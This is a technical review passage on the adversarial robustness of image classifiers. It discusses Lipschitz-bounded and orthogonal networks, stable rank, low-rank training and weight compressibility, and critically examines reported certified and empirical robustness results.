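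Liang and Huang also measured the norms of the layers in adversarially trained networks. These were similar to those in ordinary networks, except in ResNet-18 and SENet-18, where they were clearly larger. Adversarial training evidently does not make networks robust by shrinking these norms.

These results probably arise because shrinking the norms also shrinks the margins. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the weights of three layers divides both L and every margin by eight, so the network is no more robust. ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX also normally include batch normalisation, so capping a convolution's weights does not limit the norm of the layer as a whole. This may explain why ResNet-18 kept 93.6% clean accuracy with every singular value at or below 0.5.

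Liang and Huang suggest another explanation, that a network that may not use large norms might have to become steeper around the images to keep its accuracy. They point out that no function with L = 1 can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. But a classifier only has to reproduce the decision boundary, and dividing the function by 4 would not move that boundary. With two classes, the distance from an image to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with L = 1. Brau and colleagues note that this function gives the largest correct radius for every image. A limit on L therefore need not reduce accuracy in principle, although training may fail to find such a function.

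### Networks with a tight built-in bound

Both problems can be remedied by building the network so that the product bound is nearly exact, then training it to have large margins. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, each layer preserves the length of every perturbation. Every layer norm is then 1, and no layer makes the network less sensitive than the bound allows by shrinking some directions.

The Parseval penalty only makes weight matrices approximately orthogonal. To make them exactly orthogonal, a designer can train an unrestricted matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ) in the layer, where exp is the matrix exponential. W is orthogonal for any θ. In two dimensions, for example, W is always a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. Alternatively, the training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and make every update a small rotation.

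The activation function also matters, because ReLU can lose part of the difference between two inputs. These networks often sort the activations in small groups instead, for example turning (2, 5) into (5, 2), which changes the order of the values but not their size. Taking absolute values also works. Standard transformers do not fit this scheme because attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

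The loss then has to reward large margins. A safe radius of ε requires a margin of at least √2·L·ε, and a common method subtracts this amount from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least the required margin. Brau and colleagues warn that without such a loss, the guaranteed radii would be correct but close to zero.

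Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the best certified accuracies for networks of this kind. Ordinary convolutions were an obstacle. They prove that a convolution that handles each channel separately preserves length only if its filter has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means that it merely shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. Each block does the following:

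1. It mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
2. It shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and leaves the rest in place.
3. It undoes the first mixing and applies another orthogonal matrix.
4. It takes the absolute value of some of the channels.

Training updates each matrix by a small rotation, which Hu and colleagues approximate with a few matrix multiplications. Once per epoch, they replace each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors. The method takes little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion weights.

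The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025) are earlier networks with a built-in bound. The results in the last two rows use extra training images from a generative model.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
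| BRONet, generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best result is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at the same radius and 22.4% at a radius of 1, where an earlier network reached 14.2%. The two LipNeXt networks have clean accuracies of 57.0% and 41.0%.

AOL trades clean accuracy for large margins. Without generated images, it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Generated images improve every measure, as they do in adversarial training. In the same comparison, a network that kept its Lipschitz bound small through a penalty reached 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255 with generated images, almost the same as BRONet. So a penalty on the norms can work nearly as well as exact orthogonality when the loss also penalises small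 margins, which the loss used for Liang and Huang's networks did not.

The guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that rounding produced counterexamples to the certificates of a formally verified program. Someone who controlled the weights could obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's method corrects this by adding a bound on the rounding error.

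### ℓ2 guarantees and ℓ∞ attacks

The certified radii are small compared with the perturbations used in the usual test. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation that uses the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm about four times the largest radius in the table. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 rules out only those ℓ∞ attacks that change each value by less than about 0.65/255. The conversion factor is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with image size. For a 224 by 224 colour image, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers only 0.66/255 per value.

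The reason is that an ℓ∞ attacker can add up many small effects. If the gradient of the margin has an ℓ2 length of 1 and all its entries have the same magnitude, their absolute values sum to about 55. A limit on the spectral norm restricts the length but not the sum.

Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on a published CIFAR-10 network with orthogonal convolutions. The network had 72.2% clean accuracy and 8.4% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network at the time had 59.5% robust accuracy.

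A designer could instead limit the matrix norm that matches ℓ∞ attacks, which is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The safe radius in the ℓ∞ norm is then m/(2L), with L measured in that norm. Orthogonal matrices are of little use here, because their rows can have large absolute sums. A row of 1,000 equal weights with an ℓ2 length of 1 has an absolute sum of about 32, and the only orthogonal matrices whose rows all have an absolute sum of 1 simply reorder the inputs and flip some signs. One of the penalties that Liang and Huang tested targets this norm. At 1/255, ResNet-18 had between 20.0% and 38.9% accuracy with the penalty, depending on its strength, and 37.0% without it.

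## Stable rank and low-rank weights

A cap on the spectral norm limits only the largest singular value of a weight matrix. The other singular values can be anything below it, so one layer may stretch a single direction and wipe out the rest while another stretches every direction equally. The stable rank measures this difference. For a matrix W with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, in decreasing order, it is

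stable rank = ‖W‖F² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The stable rank is at least 1 and at most the rank, and the two are equal when all the nonzero singular values are the same. The stable rank changes more smoothly than the rank. If the largest singular value is 1, an extra singular value of 0.01 raises the rank by 1 but the stable rank by only 0.0001.

### Which norm stays fixed

Rearranging the definition gives

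σ₁ = ‖W‖F / √(stable rank)

Lowering the stable rank therefore raises the spectral norm if the Frobenius norm stays the same. In the table below, diag(…) stands for a matrix with the listed numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| diag(2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| diag(1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

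Replacing diag(1, 1, 1, 1) with either diag(2, 0, 0, 0) or diag(1, 0, 0, 0) lowers the stable rank from 4 to 1. The first replacement doubles the worst-case stretch, while the second leaves it unchanged.

Random noise spreads over all directions, so its typical length after the layer is proportional to the Frobenius norm. On average, diag(2, 0, 0, 0) amplifies noise no more than diag(1, 1, 1, 1) does, but an attacker who chooses the direction gets twice the effect. With diag(1, 0, 0, 0), the noise is half as large as with diag(1, 1, 1, 1), but the attacker's best result is the same. In either case, testing with random noise can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about adversarial robustness.

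Studies disagree about whether low-rank weights help, probably partly because the methods keep different norms fixed. Weight decay gives the same penalty to diag(1, 1, 1, 1) and diag(2, 0, 0, 0), so it does not stop a network from concentrating its weights in one strong direction. Barsbey and colleagues express the danger of this concentration as a general bound. Spectral normalisation prevents the largest singular value from growing. Removing a trained network's small singular values leaves the largest unchanged, but further training can then increase it.

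Keeping the spectral norm fixed is not enough for robustness either. If two classes differ mainly in their second coordinate, the weight matrix diag(1, 0, 0, 0) removes most of the margin between them.

### Stable Rank Normalization

Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, proposed a way to set the stable rank of each layer directly. Dividing W by a constant, as spectral normalisation does, leaves the stable rank unchanged. Their method instead looks for the matrix Ŵ closest to W that has the desired stable rank r:

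min over Ŵ of ‖W − Ŵ‖F², with stable rank(Ŵ) = r and the k largest singular values unchanged

The designer chooses k. For k = 1, the solution keeps the largest singular value and multiplies all the others by the same factor,

γ = σ₁ · √(r − 1) / √(σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For k = 0, no singular value has to stay fixed, and the problem is no longer convex. Sanyal and colleagues still prove that it has a unique solution and give a formula for that solution. For diag(1, 1, 1, 1) and a target stable rank of 2, the formulas give the last two rows of this table.

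| Change | New singular values | Spectral norm | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete two singular values | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Keep the largest (k = 1) | 1, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Keep none fixed (k = 0) | 1.37, 0.79, 0.79, 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.52 |

The closest matrix with a lower stable rank has a larger spectral norm than the original. For neural networks, the method avoids this by using k = 1 and fixing the spectral norm first. At each training step it does the following to every layer:

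1. It estimates the largest singular value and its direction with one round of power iteration.
2. It divides W by that value, so the spectral norm becomes 1.
3. It separates the part of the matrix that belongs to the largest singular value from the rest.
4. If the Frobenius norm of the rest exceeds √(r − 1), it shrinks the rest to that size.

The squared Frobenius norm is then 1 + (r − 1) = r. Because the spectral norm is 1, the stable rank is also r. The extra computation is negligible, since spectral normalisation already uses the power iteration.

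Sanyal and colleagues used stable rank normalisation to improve accuracy on clean test images. Theoretical bounds on the gap between training and test error contain the product of the squared spectral norms, multiplied by the sum of the stable ranks, similar to the bound of Farnia and colleagues. Spectral normalisation reduces only the product of the norms. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer residual network reached 73.2% clean accuracy with stable rank normalisation, 71.5% with spectral normalisation alone and 72.4% with neither. Networks with a limited stable rank were also worse at memorising random labels, which Sanyal and colleagues count as an advantage.

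They also argue that a low stable rank makes a layer less sensitive to noise. If the noise is random and scales with the length of the input x, the expected squared change in the output of a linear layer, relative to the squared output, is

‖W‖F² · ‖x‖² / ‖Wx‖² ≥ stable rank

The inequality holds because ‖Wx‖ is at most σ₁‖x‖. A lower stable rank lowers this minimum, though the actual sensitivity can stay well above it. If an attacker chooses the direction, σ₁² replaces ‖W‖F² in the formula and the minimum is 1 for any stable rank, so the argument does not apply to adversarial examples.

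A second experiment comes closer to measuring sensitivity. Sanyal and colleagues applied the method to a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real images from generated ones and so helps to train an image generator. For pairs of one real and one generated image, they divided the difference in the discriminator's outputs by the distance between the images. These slopes became smaller as the stable rank fell, even though the cap on each layer's spectral norm stayed the same. At the lowest setting, a tenth of the maximum possible rank, the slopes fell towards zero, and the discriminator lost its margin between real and generated images and could no longer tell them apart.

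These experiments do not include adversarial attacks, and the slope between two distant images is a poor guide to the slope in the steepest direction near one of them.

### Low-rank weights in adversarially trained networks

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, examined the weights of networks that were already robust. They measured effective rank as the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) divided by the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 2 for diag(1, 1, 1, 1) and 1 for diag(2, 0, 0, 0), and it differs from the entropy-based measure of the same name. They measured effective sparsity as the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Frobenius norm, so a lower value means a sparser matrix.

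Langenberg and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, then continued training both on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 0.05. In the fully connected network, the weights became sparser and their effective rank fell. Both changes were clearest in the first layer, where the weights went from apparent noise to a visible pattern. In the convolutional network, the first two layers became much sparser, but the effective rank of the second layer fell only slightly. They conclude that adversarial training leads to low-rank and sparse weights, though their measurements show this only for some layers of two small networks.

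They offer a theoretical reason why low rank might help. Suppose the data lie in a subspace and a linear classifier has weights w. Replacing w with its projection Qw onto that subspace doesn't change predictions on clean data, because the removed part had no effect on them. If Qw is at least as sparse as w by their measure, it is also at least as robust to ℓ∞ attacks, because the sum of its absolute weights cannot be larger.

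The condition on sparsity matters because projecting the weights can make a classifier more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose all the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the classifier uses only the first coordinate, so w = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Projecting w onto this line gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its length falls from 1 to 0.71, which helps against ℓ2 attacks, but the sum of its absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.5, which helps an ℓ∞ attacker. The theorem also concerns directions that the data leave unused, like those in the results of Melamed and colleagues, so it gives no reason to expect a benefit from a low-rank matrix that keeps the wrong directions.

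Langenberg and colleagues tested whether such weights make a network robust by training on clean images with two penalties, one on the sum of the absolute weights and one on the nuclear norm. Attacks with a budget of 0.05 changed almost all of the ordinary networks' correct predictions. The penalties reduced this share substantially, and a stronger nuclear-norm penalty on the convolutional network's second layer reduced it further. None of the networks was as robust as an adversarially trained one.

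On Fashion-MNIST, the sparsity penalty alone lowered clean accuracy from 90.4% to 89.2%, and adding the strongest nuclear-norm penalty lowered it much further, to 84.0%. Adversarial training with PGD was more robust than this combination and also more accurate on clean images, at 86.4%.

Low rank may not have caused the gain. The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the weights, so penalising it also shrinks them. A gradient step on it subtracts the same amount from every nonzero singular value. Singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0 after a reduction of 0.5. The rank falls from 3 to 2 and the stable rank from 1.31 to 1.11, but the spectral norm also falls by a quarter. Langenberg and colleagues did not compare the penalty with one that shrinks the weights equally without lowering their rank. The effects of sparsity and low rank are also hard to separate, because the sparsity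 penalty alone lowered the effective rank of the first layer in the fully connected network. Their attacks included PGD with 20 steps, but their budget was 0.05, a sixth of the 0.3 that Ye and colleagues used on MNIST.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) instead links robustness to a higher effective rank, using the entropy-based measure. However, it studies robustness to injected noise and treats Langenberg's result on adversarial inputs as a separate case.

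### Training inside a low rank

Engineers usually choose low-rank weights to save memory and computation. They write the matrix of an n-by-m layer as

W = U S Vᵀ

where U and V have r columns each, all perpendicular and of length 1, and S is a small r-by-r matrix called the core. W then has rank r and the same nonzero singular values as S. The layer needs r(n + m + r) numbers instead of nm. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank of 49 removes about 80% of them.

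Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues, in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023), found that networks trained with low-rank weights were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than ordinary ones. On MNIST, the condition numbers of low-rank layers grew by orders of magnitude during training, while those of an ordinary network's layers grew moderately. They attribute this to the low-rank network compensating for its missing parameters with very large singular values.

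Their remedy, CondLR, keeps all the singular values of S within a narrow band. After each training step, it computes their root mean square s and moves any value outside [s − ε, s + ε] to the nearer endpoint. With ε = τs/(2 + τ), the condition number of S cannot exceed 1 + τ. For example, if s is 2 and τ is 0.1, the band runs from 1.905 to 2.095.

CondLR pushes the stable rank in the opposite direction from stable rank normalisation. It reduces the number of directions a layer keeps to r but makes their singular values nearly equal, so the stable rank is close to r, the highest value it can have at that rank.

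Savostianova and colleagues justify the band with a bound on the network's relative sensitivity, which is the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. They state that this sensitivity is at most the product of the layers' condition numbers and a factor for each activation function. Feng and colleagues gave a similar argument for pruned weights. With low-rank layers, however, the bound can fail unless each layer's input lies in the directions that the layer keeps. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) has a condition number of 1, counting only nonzero singular values, and maps the image (0.1, 1) to (0.1, 0). Adding (0.1, 0) to the image doubles the output, although this perturbation is only about a tenth as long as the image. ReLU is also not among the activation functions for which Savostianova and colleagues bound the activation factor.

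The argument therefore rests on the experiments. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under a one-step ℓ∞ attack. All the networks were trained on clean images. The larger attack budget, 0.006, is about 1.5/255.

| Weights | Share removed | Clean accuracy | Attack at 0.002 | Attack at 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 91.0% | 75.2% | 45.9% |
| Orthogonal, full rank | 0% | 89.6% | 74.5% | 45.3% |
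| Plain low rank | 50% | 90.0% | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Plain low rank | 80% | 88.1% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| CondLR, condition number 1 | 50% | 91.0% | 74.6% | 42.9% |
| CondLR, at most 1.1 | 50% | 90.9% | 74.1% | 48.8% |
| CondLR, at most 1.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 72.3% | 50.2% |
| CondLR, at most 1.1 | 80% | 90.5% | 71.2% | 40.1% |

Plain low-rank training clearly reduces robustness here, and the band recovers most of the loss. The evidence that conditioning makes a network more robust than an ordinary one is much weaker. The full-rank orthogonal network has perfectly conditioned weights but is no more robust than the ordinary network. At 50% compression and the larger budget, the loosest band did best and the perfectly conditioned network did worst, the reverse of what the theory predicts. At a budget of 0.002, every compressed network was less robust than the ordinary one. The lead at 0.006 could therefore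 mean that the one-step attack becomes less effective on these networks as the budget grows.

In the preprint of the paper, which used a slightly different learning rate schedule, Savostianova and colleagues reported 52.1% for the network with a condition number of at most 1.1 and half its weights removed, compared with 48.8% in the conference version. This difference gives a sense of how much such results vary, and it is larger than that network's lead over the ordinary one.

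They also tested a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. At the largest budget, about 0.4/255, the ordinary network kept 74.4% accuracy, while CondLR kept about 74% with half the weights removed and 71 to 72% with four-fifths removed. But the one-step attack reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all these networks, one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. Either the gradients were a poor guide for PGD or its settings were poor.

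The band may also help by making training more stable. The updates to U and V in this kind of method involve the inverse of SSᵀ, so a singular value of 0.01 can magnify part of an update by a factor of 10,000. At 50% compression, one low-rank method without the band reached only 84.3% clean accuracy, while CondLR reached about 91%. Some of CondLR's advantage under attack could come from this higher clean accuracy.

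Deleting small singular values from a trained network can affect robustness differently from training inside a low rank. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that language models lost less accuracy under attack after low-rank factorisation. It cites the same theory, reasoning that removing the smallest singular values lowers the condition number. This result fits the distinction between the norms, since truncation leaves the largest singular value unchanged, while training inside a low rank lets it grow. However, compression can lower clean accuracy, so a smaller drop does not necessarily mean higher accuracy under attack.

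### Evening out the low-rank core

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the hard band with a penalty on the core:

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖F, where α² = ‖S‖F² / r

The number α² is the average of the squared singular values, and R is √r times their standard deviation. It is zero when they are all equal. The Parseval penalty pulls every singular value towards 1, whereas this one pulls them towards their own average. A small R keeps the condition number small as long as the smallest singular value σᵣ is not close to zero:

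κ(S) ≤ exp( R(S) / (√2 · σᵣ²) )

For singular values of 2 and 1, R is 2.12 and the bound is about 4.5, compared with a true condition number of 2.

CondLR needs a fixed rank for every layer, but this method adjusts the rank during training:

1. It adds the directions of the current gradients to U and V, which doubles the rank.
2. It trains the enlarged core for several steps with the penalty.
3. It computes the singular values of the core and discards the smallest, up to a set threshold.

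The penalty takes little compute because S is small. For a large vision transformer on ImageNet, it lengthened one pass through the data from about 26 to 28 minutes.

In the ordinary VGG16 network, one layer had 128 singular values between 0.94 and 1.86. Plain low-rank training reduced their number to 64 but widened the range to between 0.82 and 2.78. The condition number rose from 1.97 to 3.38, and the largest singular value rose by about half. Either change could explain the loss of robustness. The penalty acts on both, because training can lower R by making the singular values more equal or by shrinking them all. Halving every singular value divides R by four.

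Schotthöfer and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs in 21 land-use classes. The networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under a one-step attack with a nominal budget of 0.3. This attack changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, so only the value with the largest gradient changes by the full amount. The budget is therefore not comparable with 8/255.

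| Data and network | Weights removed | Full rank | Plain low rank | Low rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG16 | 95–96% | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| UCM, VGG11 | 95% | 39.5% | 28.9% | 32.9% |
| UCM, vision transformer | 87–88% | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 94% | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 95% | 31.8% | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 73–75% | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |
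| ImageNet, vision transformer | 58% | 16.0% | 15.5% | 25.2% |

The penalty improved on plain low-rank training every time, with almost no change in clean accuracy. At over 94% compression, the regularised networks in the table are all less robust than the full-rank ones, although the paper's summary describes full-rank robustness as recovered or improved at that level. The gap is small in three of the four cases and sometimes disappears at smaller budgets. The regularised networks clearly beat full rank only for two transformers that kept at least a quarter of their weights.

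Schotthöfer and colleagues also report the best-performing penalty strength separately for each attack, so the results for a given architecture under different attacks can come from different networks. This makes the method look better than it is, because a defender has to choose one network without knowing which attack is coming.

The largest gains were against a five-step attack called Mixup, but they are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG16 kept 71.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.025 and 16.1% at 0.75, while the regularised low-rank version kept 87.6% and 81.3%. The regularised version lost only about six points while the budget grew thirtyfold, which suggests that the attack was failing. Schotthöfer and colleagues suspect that the network resists a particular component of this attack but leave the question for later work.

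They also compare their method with CondLR on VGG16 and CIFAR-10. Under a one-step attack of size 0.006, their network kept 54.2% accuracy with 94% of its weights removed, while CondLR kept 50.2% with half removed and 36.7% with 80% removed. The CondLR figures come from the earlier paper, where the ordinary network had 45.9% accuracy, against 53.7% in the new experiments. Compared with the ordinary network in the same experiments, CondLR gained 4.3 points with half the weights removed and lost 9.2 with 80% removed. The newer method gained only 0.5 points, but with 94% removed.

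In *Exploring Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Low-rank Constrained Neural Networks*, Park, Schotthöfer and Schnake found that low-rank training was also not a sufficient defence against transfer attacks, which used adversarial images generated without the low-rank weights. Some low-rank networks did worse than expected relative to ordinary ones, and controlling their singular values again helped.

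The experiment that best separates the effects of rank and conditioning applies the penalty without compression. On UCM, the penalty at its best setting raised the full-rank VGG16's accuracy under the one-step attack at 0.3 from 55.0% to 68.0%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 92.5%. The compressed network with the penalty had 53.3% accuracy under the same attack. In this case, the gain came from the penalty on the singular values, and reducing the rank lowered accuracy under attack by about 15 points.

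## How concentrated weights create sensitive directions

Low-rank training can leave a layer with a few directions that amplify perturbations much more than the rest. Barsbey and colleagues, in a 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations paper, treat this as one case of a wider problem. They argue that when training concentrates a network's weights in a few neurons or singular values, the network becomes easier to compress but also easier to fool. If so, the weakness exists before anyone prunes the network.

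### Measuring concentration

A list of numbers is compressible if a few of them make up nearly all of the total. Suppose we keep the k largest entries of a vector θ and set the others to zero, which gives θₖ. The relative error is

η = ‖θ − θₖ‖₁ / ‖θ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The smaller η is for a given k, the more compressible the vector.

Barsbey and colleagues apply this to two lists for each weight matrix: its singular values (spectral compressibility) and the sum of absolute weights in each row (neuron compressibility). A row holds the incoming weights of one neuron, or of one filter in a convolutional layer, so if a few rows dominate, an engineer can delete most of the neurons with little effect.

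The spread β measures how unequal the k largest entries are. The k-th largest entry is (1 − β) times the largest. For example, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) have the same relative error for k = 2, about 0.14, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second has a spread of 0.

Doubling every weight changes neither η nor β, but it doubles how far the layer can stretch a perturbation, so compressibility alone cannot determine sensitivity. Barsbey and colleagues therefore bound each layer's norm by the product of a structure factor and a scale factor, which is the Frobenius norm.

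### From concentration to a higher loss

For singular values, their Theorem 3.1 states that an h-by-h matrix satisfies

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − η)/(1 − β) · √h/k · ‖W‖F

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm. At a fixed Frobenius norm, the bound rises when fewer singular values dominate, and when those few are more unequal. The proof takes two steps. Each of the k largest singular values is at least (1 − β) times the very largest, so their sum is at least k(1 − β)‖W‖₂. That sum is also a share 1 − η of the total, and the total is at most √h·‖W‖F.

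The version for neurons is

‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − η)/(1 − β) · (√(h·r) + h·ηᵣ)/k · ‖W‖F

Here ‖W‖∞, the norm that matches ℓ∞ attacks, is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Each row has r large weights, and ηᵣ is the relative ℓ2 error from dropping the others. Concentrating the weights in a few rows raises this bound, but sparsity within the rows lowers it.

Both effects appear in a 400-by-400 matrix whose Frobenius norm is fixed at 1. If all the weights are equal, every row sums to 1. If only one row is nonzero and it holds 400 weights of 0.05, the largest row sum rises to 20. With a single nonzero weight of 1, the largest row sum is 1 again.

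A rising upper bound does not prove that the spectral norm itself rises. The formula for stable rank does prove this for singular values, because if only k of them are nonzero, the largest is at least ‖W‖F/√k. With a Frobenius norm of 1, going from 400 equal singular values to 4 raises the spectral norm from 0.05 to 0.5. The theorem's bound rises from 0.05 to 5, so it is exact for the matrix that cannot be compressed and ten times too large for the compressible one. A bound of 5 also exceeds the Frobenius norm, which the spectral norm never does. The excess comes from the second step of the proof, which is exact only when all h singular values are equal.

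The product of the layer bounds is an upper bound on L, the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last representation. This product overestimates L when consecutive layers stretch different directions, so Barsbey and colleagues multiply it by an alignment term for pairs of neighbouring layers. The term compares the most that the dominant parts of two layers can jointly stretch a vector, under the worst pattern of active ReLUs, with the product of the two layers' norms. It is close to zero if the second layer maps the first layer's dominant output direction to nearly zero. The term also includes a remainder, which vanishes for very compressible weights but can push the term above 1 for others. The correction therefore works best for very compressible weights, which also have the worst layer bounds.

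The last step goes from L to the loss. For two classes and the cross-entropy loss, with c for the weights of the final layer,

average loss under attack ≤ average clean loss + ε · L · ‖c‖

A perturbation of size ε moves the representation by at most εL. This lowers the correct score by at most εL‖c‖, and cross-entropy cannot rise by more than the score falls. The norm of c is the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks.

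To test the bound, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the rank of the hidden layers. The bound was about ten times the measured difference between attacked and clean loss, but closely correlated with it. They varied only rank, though, so any quantity that changes steadily with rank would also correlate well. The product of the spectral norms rose with compressibility as expected, while the alignment term followed no consistent pattern, so most of the bound's variation came from the layer norms.

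A bound on L covers the whole input space, but Liang and Huang had proved that a network can be robust even if it is very steep far from any image. To examine this, Barsbey and colleagues took 1,000 test images and divided how far each image's representation moved under attack by the size of the perturbation. Across networks, the largest of these ratios correlated closely with the average. They treat the largest ratio as a stand-in for L, but they measured all the ratios near real images, so the test doesn't show that steepness elsewhere matters.

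### Where the attacks go

Langenberg and colleagues found that a nuclear-norm penalty made small networks somewhat more robust. Barsbey and colleagues later used the same penalty on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 400 units, but rescaled that layer's weights to a fixed Frobenius norm at every training step. With the norm fixed, stronger penalties made the network easier to prune but sharply lowered its accuracy under attack.

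The rescaling probably explains the opposite result. In the earlier example, the penalty reduced singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Restoring the original Frobenius norm turns them into 2.17, 0.72 and 0, so the largest stretch ends up greater than it was before the penalty.

The proposed mechanism can be checked inside the network. In terms of the singular values, the first layer turns a perturbation δ into

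Wδ = σ₁(v₁ᵀδ)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀδ)u₂ + …

where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the output direction it leads to, and vᵢᵀδ is the part of the perturbation that lies along vᵢ. If σ₁ is much larger than the rest, an attacker gains most by putting the whole perturbation along v₁. The image itself usually lies mostly in other directions, so the perturbation grows relative to the image's own representation.

Barsbey and colleagues observed both effects. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with 400 hidden units, one ordinary and one made compressible by the nuclear-norm penalty, and plotted how the perturbations of 100 images aligned with the 20 strongest directions. The perturbations were spread across all 20 directions in the ordinary network but concentrated on a few in the compressible one. The compressible network's representations also moved further relative to their length, both before and after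 the ReLU.

Hiding a network's weights from an attacker gives little protection. In an example with a single image, PGD settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step, and NES, an attack that uses only the logits, also found it after about 200 steps. NES tries random perturbations and averages them, weighted by their effect on the loss. A perturbation that happens to lie slightly along a very sensitive direction therefore pulls the average strongly that way.

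### Larger networks and adversarial training

For CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues first trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, again at a fixed Frobenius norm. They limited the rank of the layers to make the singular values compressible, and used group lasso to make the neurons compressible. Group lasso penalises the sum of the rows' ℓ2 lengths, which tends to shrink whole rows to zero. Robust accuracy and the ratio of robust to clean accuracy both fell as either kind of compressibility rose. The fall in the ratio means that the loss of robust accuracy was not just a side effect of worse classification.

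They attacked the networks with AutoPGD, the form of PGD that AutoAttack uses. For networks without adversarial training, they used budgets of 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.125 in the ℓ2 norm, a quarter of the standard values, because the standard budgets would have left too little accuracy to compare.

The pattern was the same in an 18-layer residual network with ordinary weight decay in place of the fixed norm and a group lasso changed to penalise the inequality between rows but not their size. It also held in VGG16 on CIFAR-100, in a wide residual network on SVHN, and with the attacks swapped, using ℓ2 attacks on row-sparse networks and ℓ∞ attacks on low-rank ones.

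The clearest figures come from a Swin Transformer, an image classifier that applies attention within small windows of the image. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on SVHN with penalties of different strengths on its neurons.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
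| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The strongest penalty lowered robust accuracy by 30 points but clean accuracy by only 1.4. Mild penalties did little harm, and strengths of 0.001 and 0.005 gave nearly the same results.

Adversarial training did not remove the effect. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an ordinary residual network and a strongly row-sparse one for ten epochs with different shares of attacked images. A larger share raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy in both, but the ordinary network had the better trade-off throughout. When they trained networks adversarially from the start at 8/255, with attacked images making up half of each batch, robust accuracy was higher overall but still fell as compressibility increased. Low-rank networks behaved the same way under ℓ2 attacks.

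The vulnerability to adversarial attacks also carries over to new tasks. Researchers trained a residual network on CIFAR-100 with increasing row sparsity, then trained a new linear classifier on its representations to label CIFAR-10 images. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was, even though the classifier itself had no sparsity penalty. Constraining the weights had made the representations fragile, and training the new classifier on ordinary images did not fix this.

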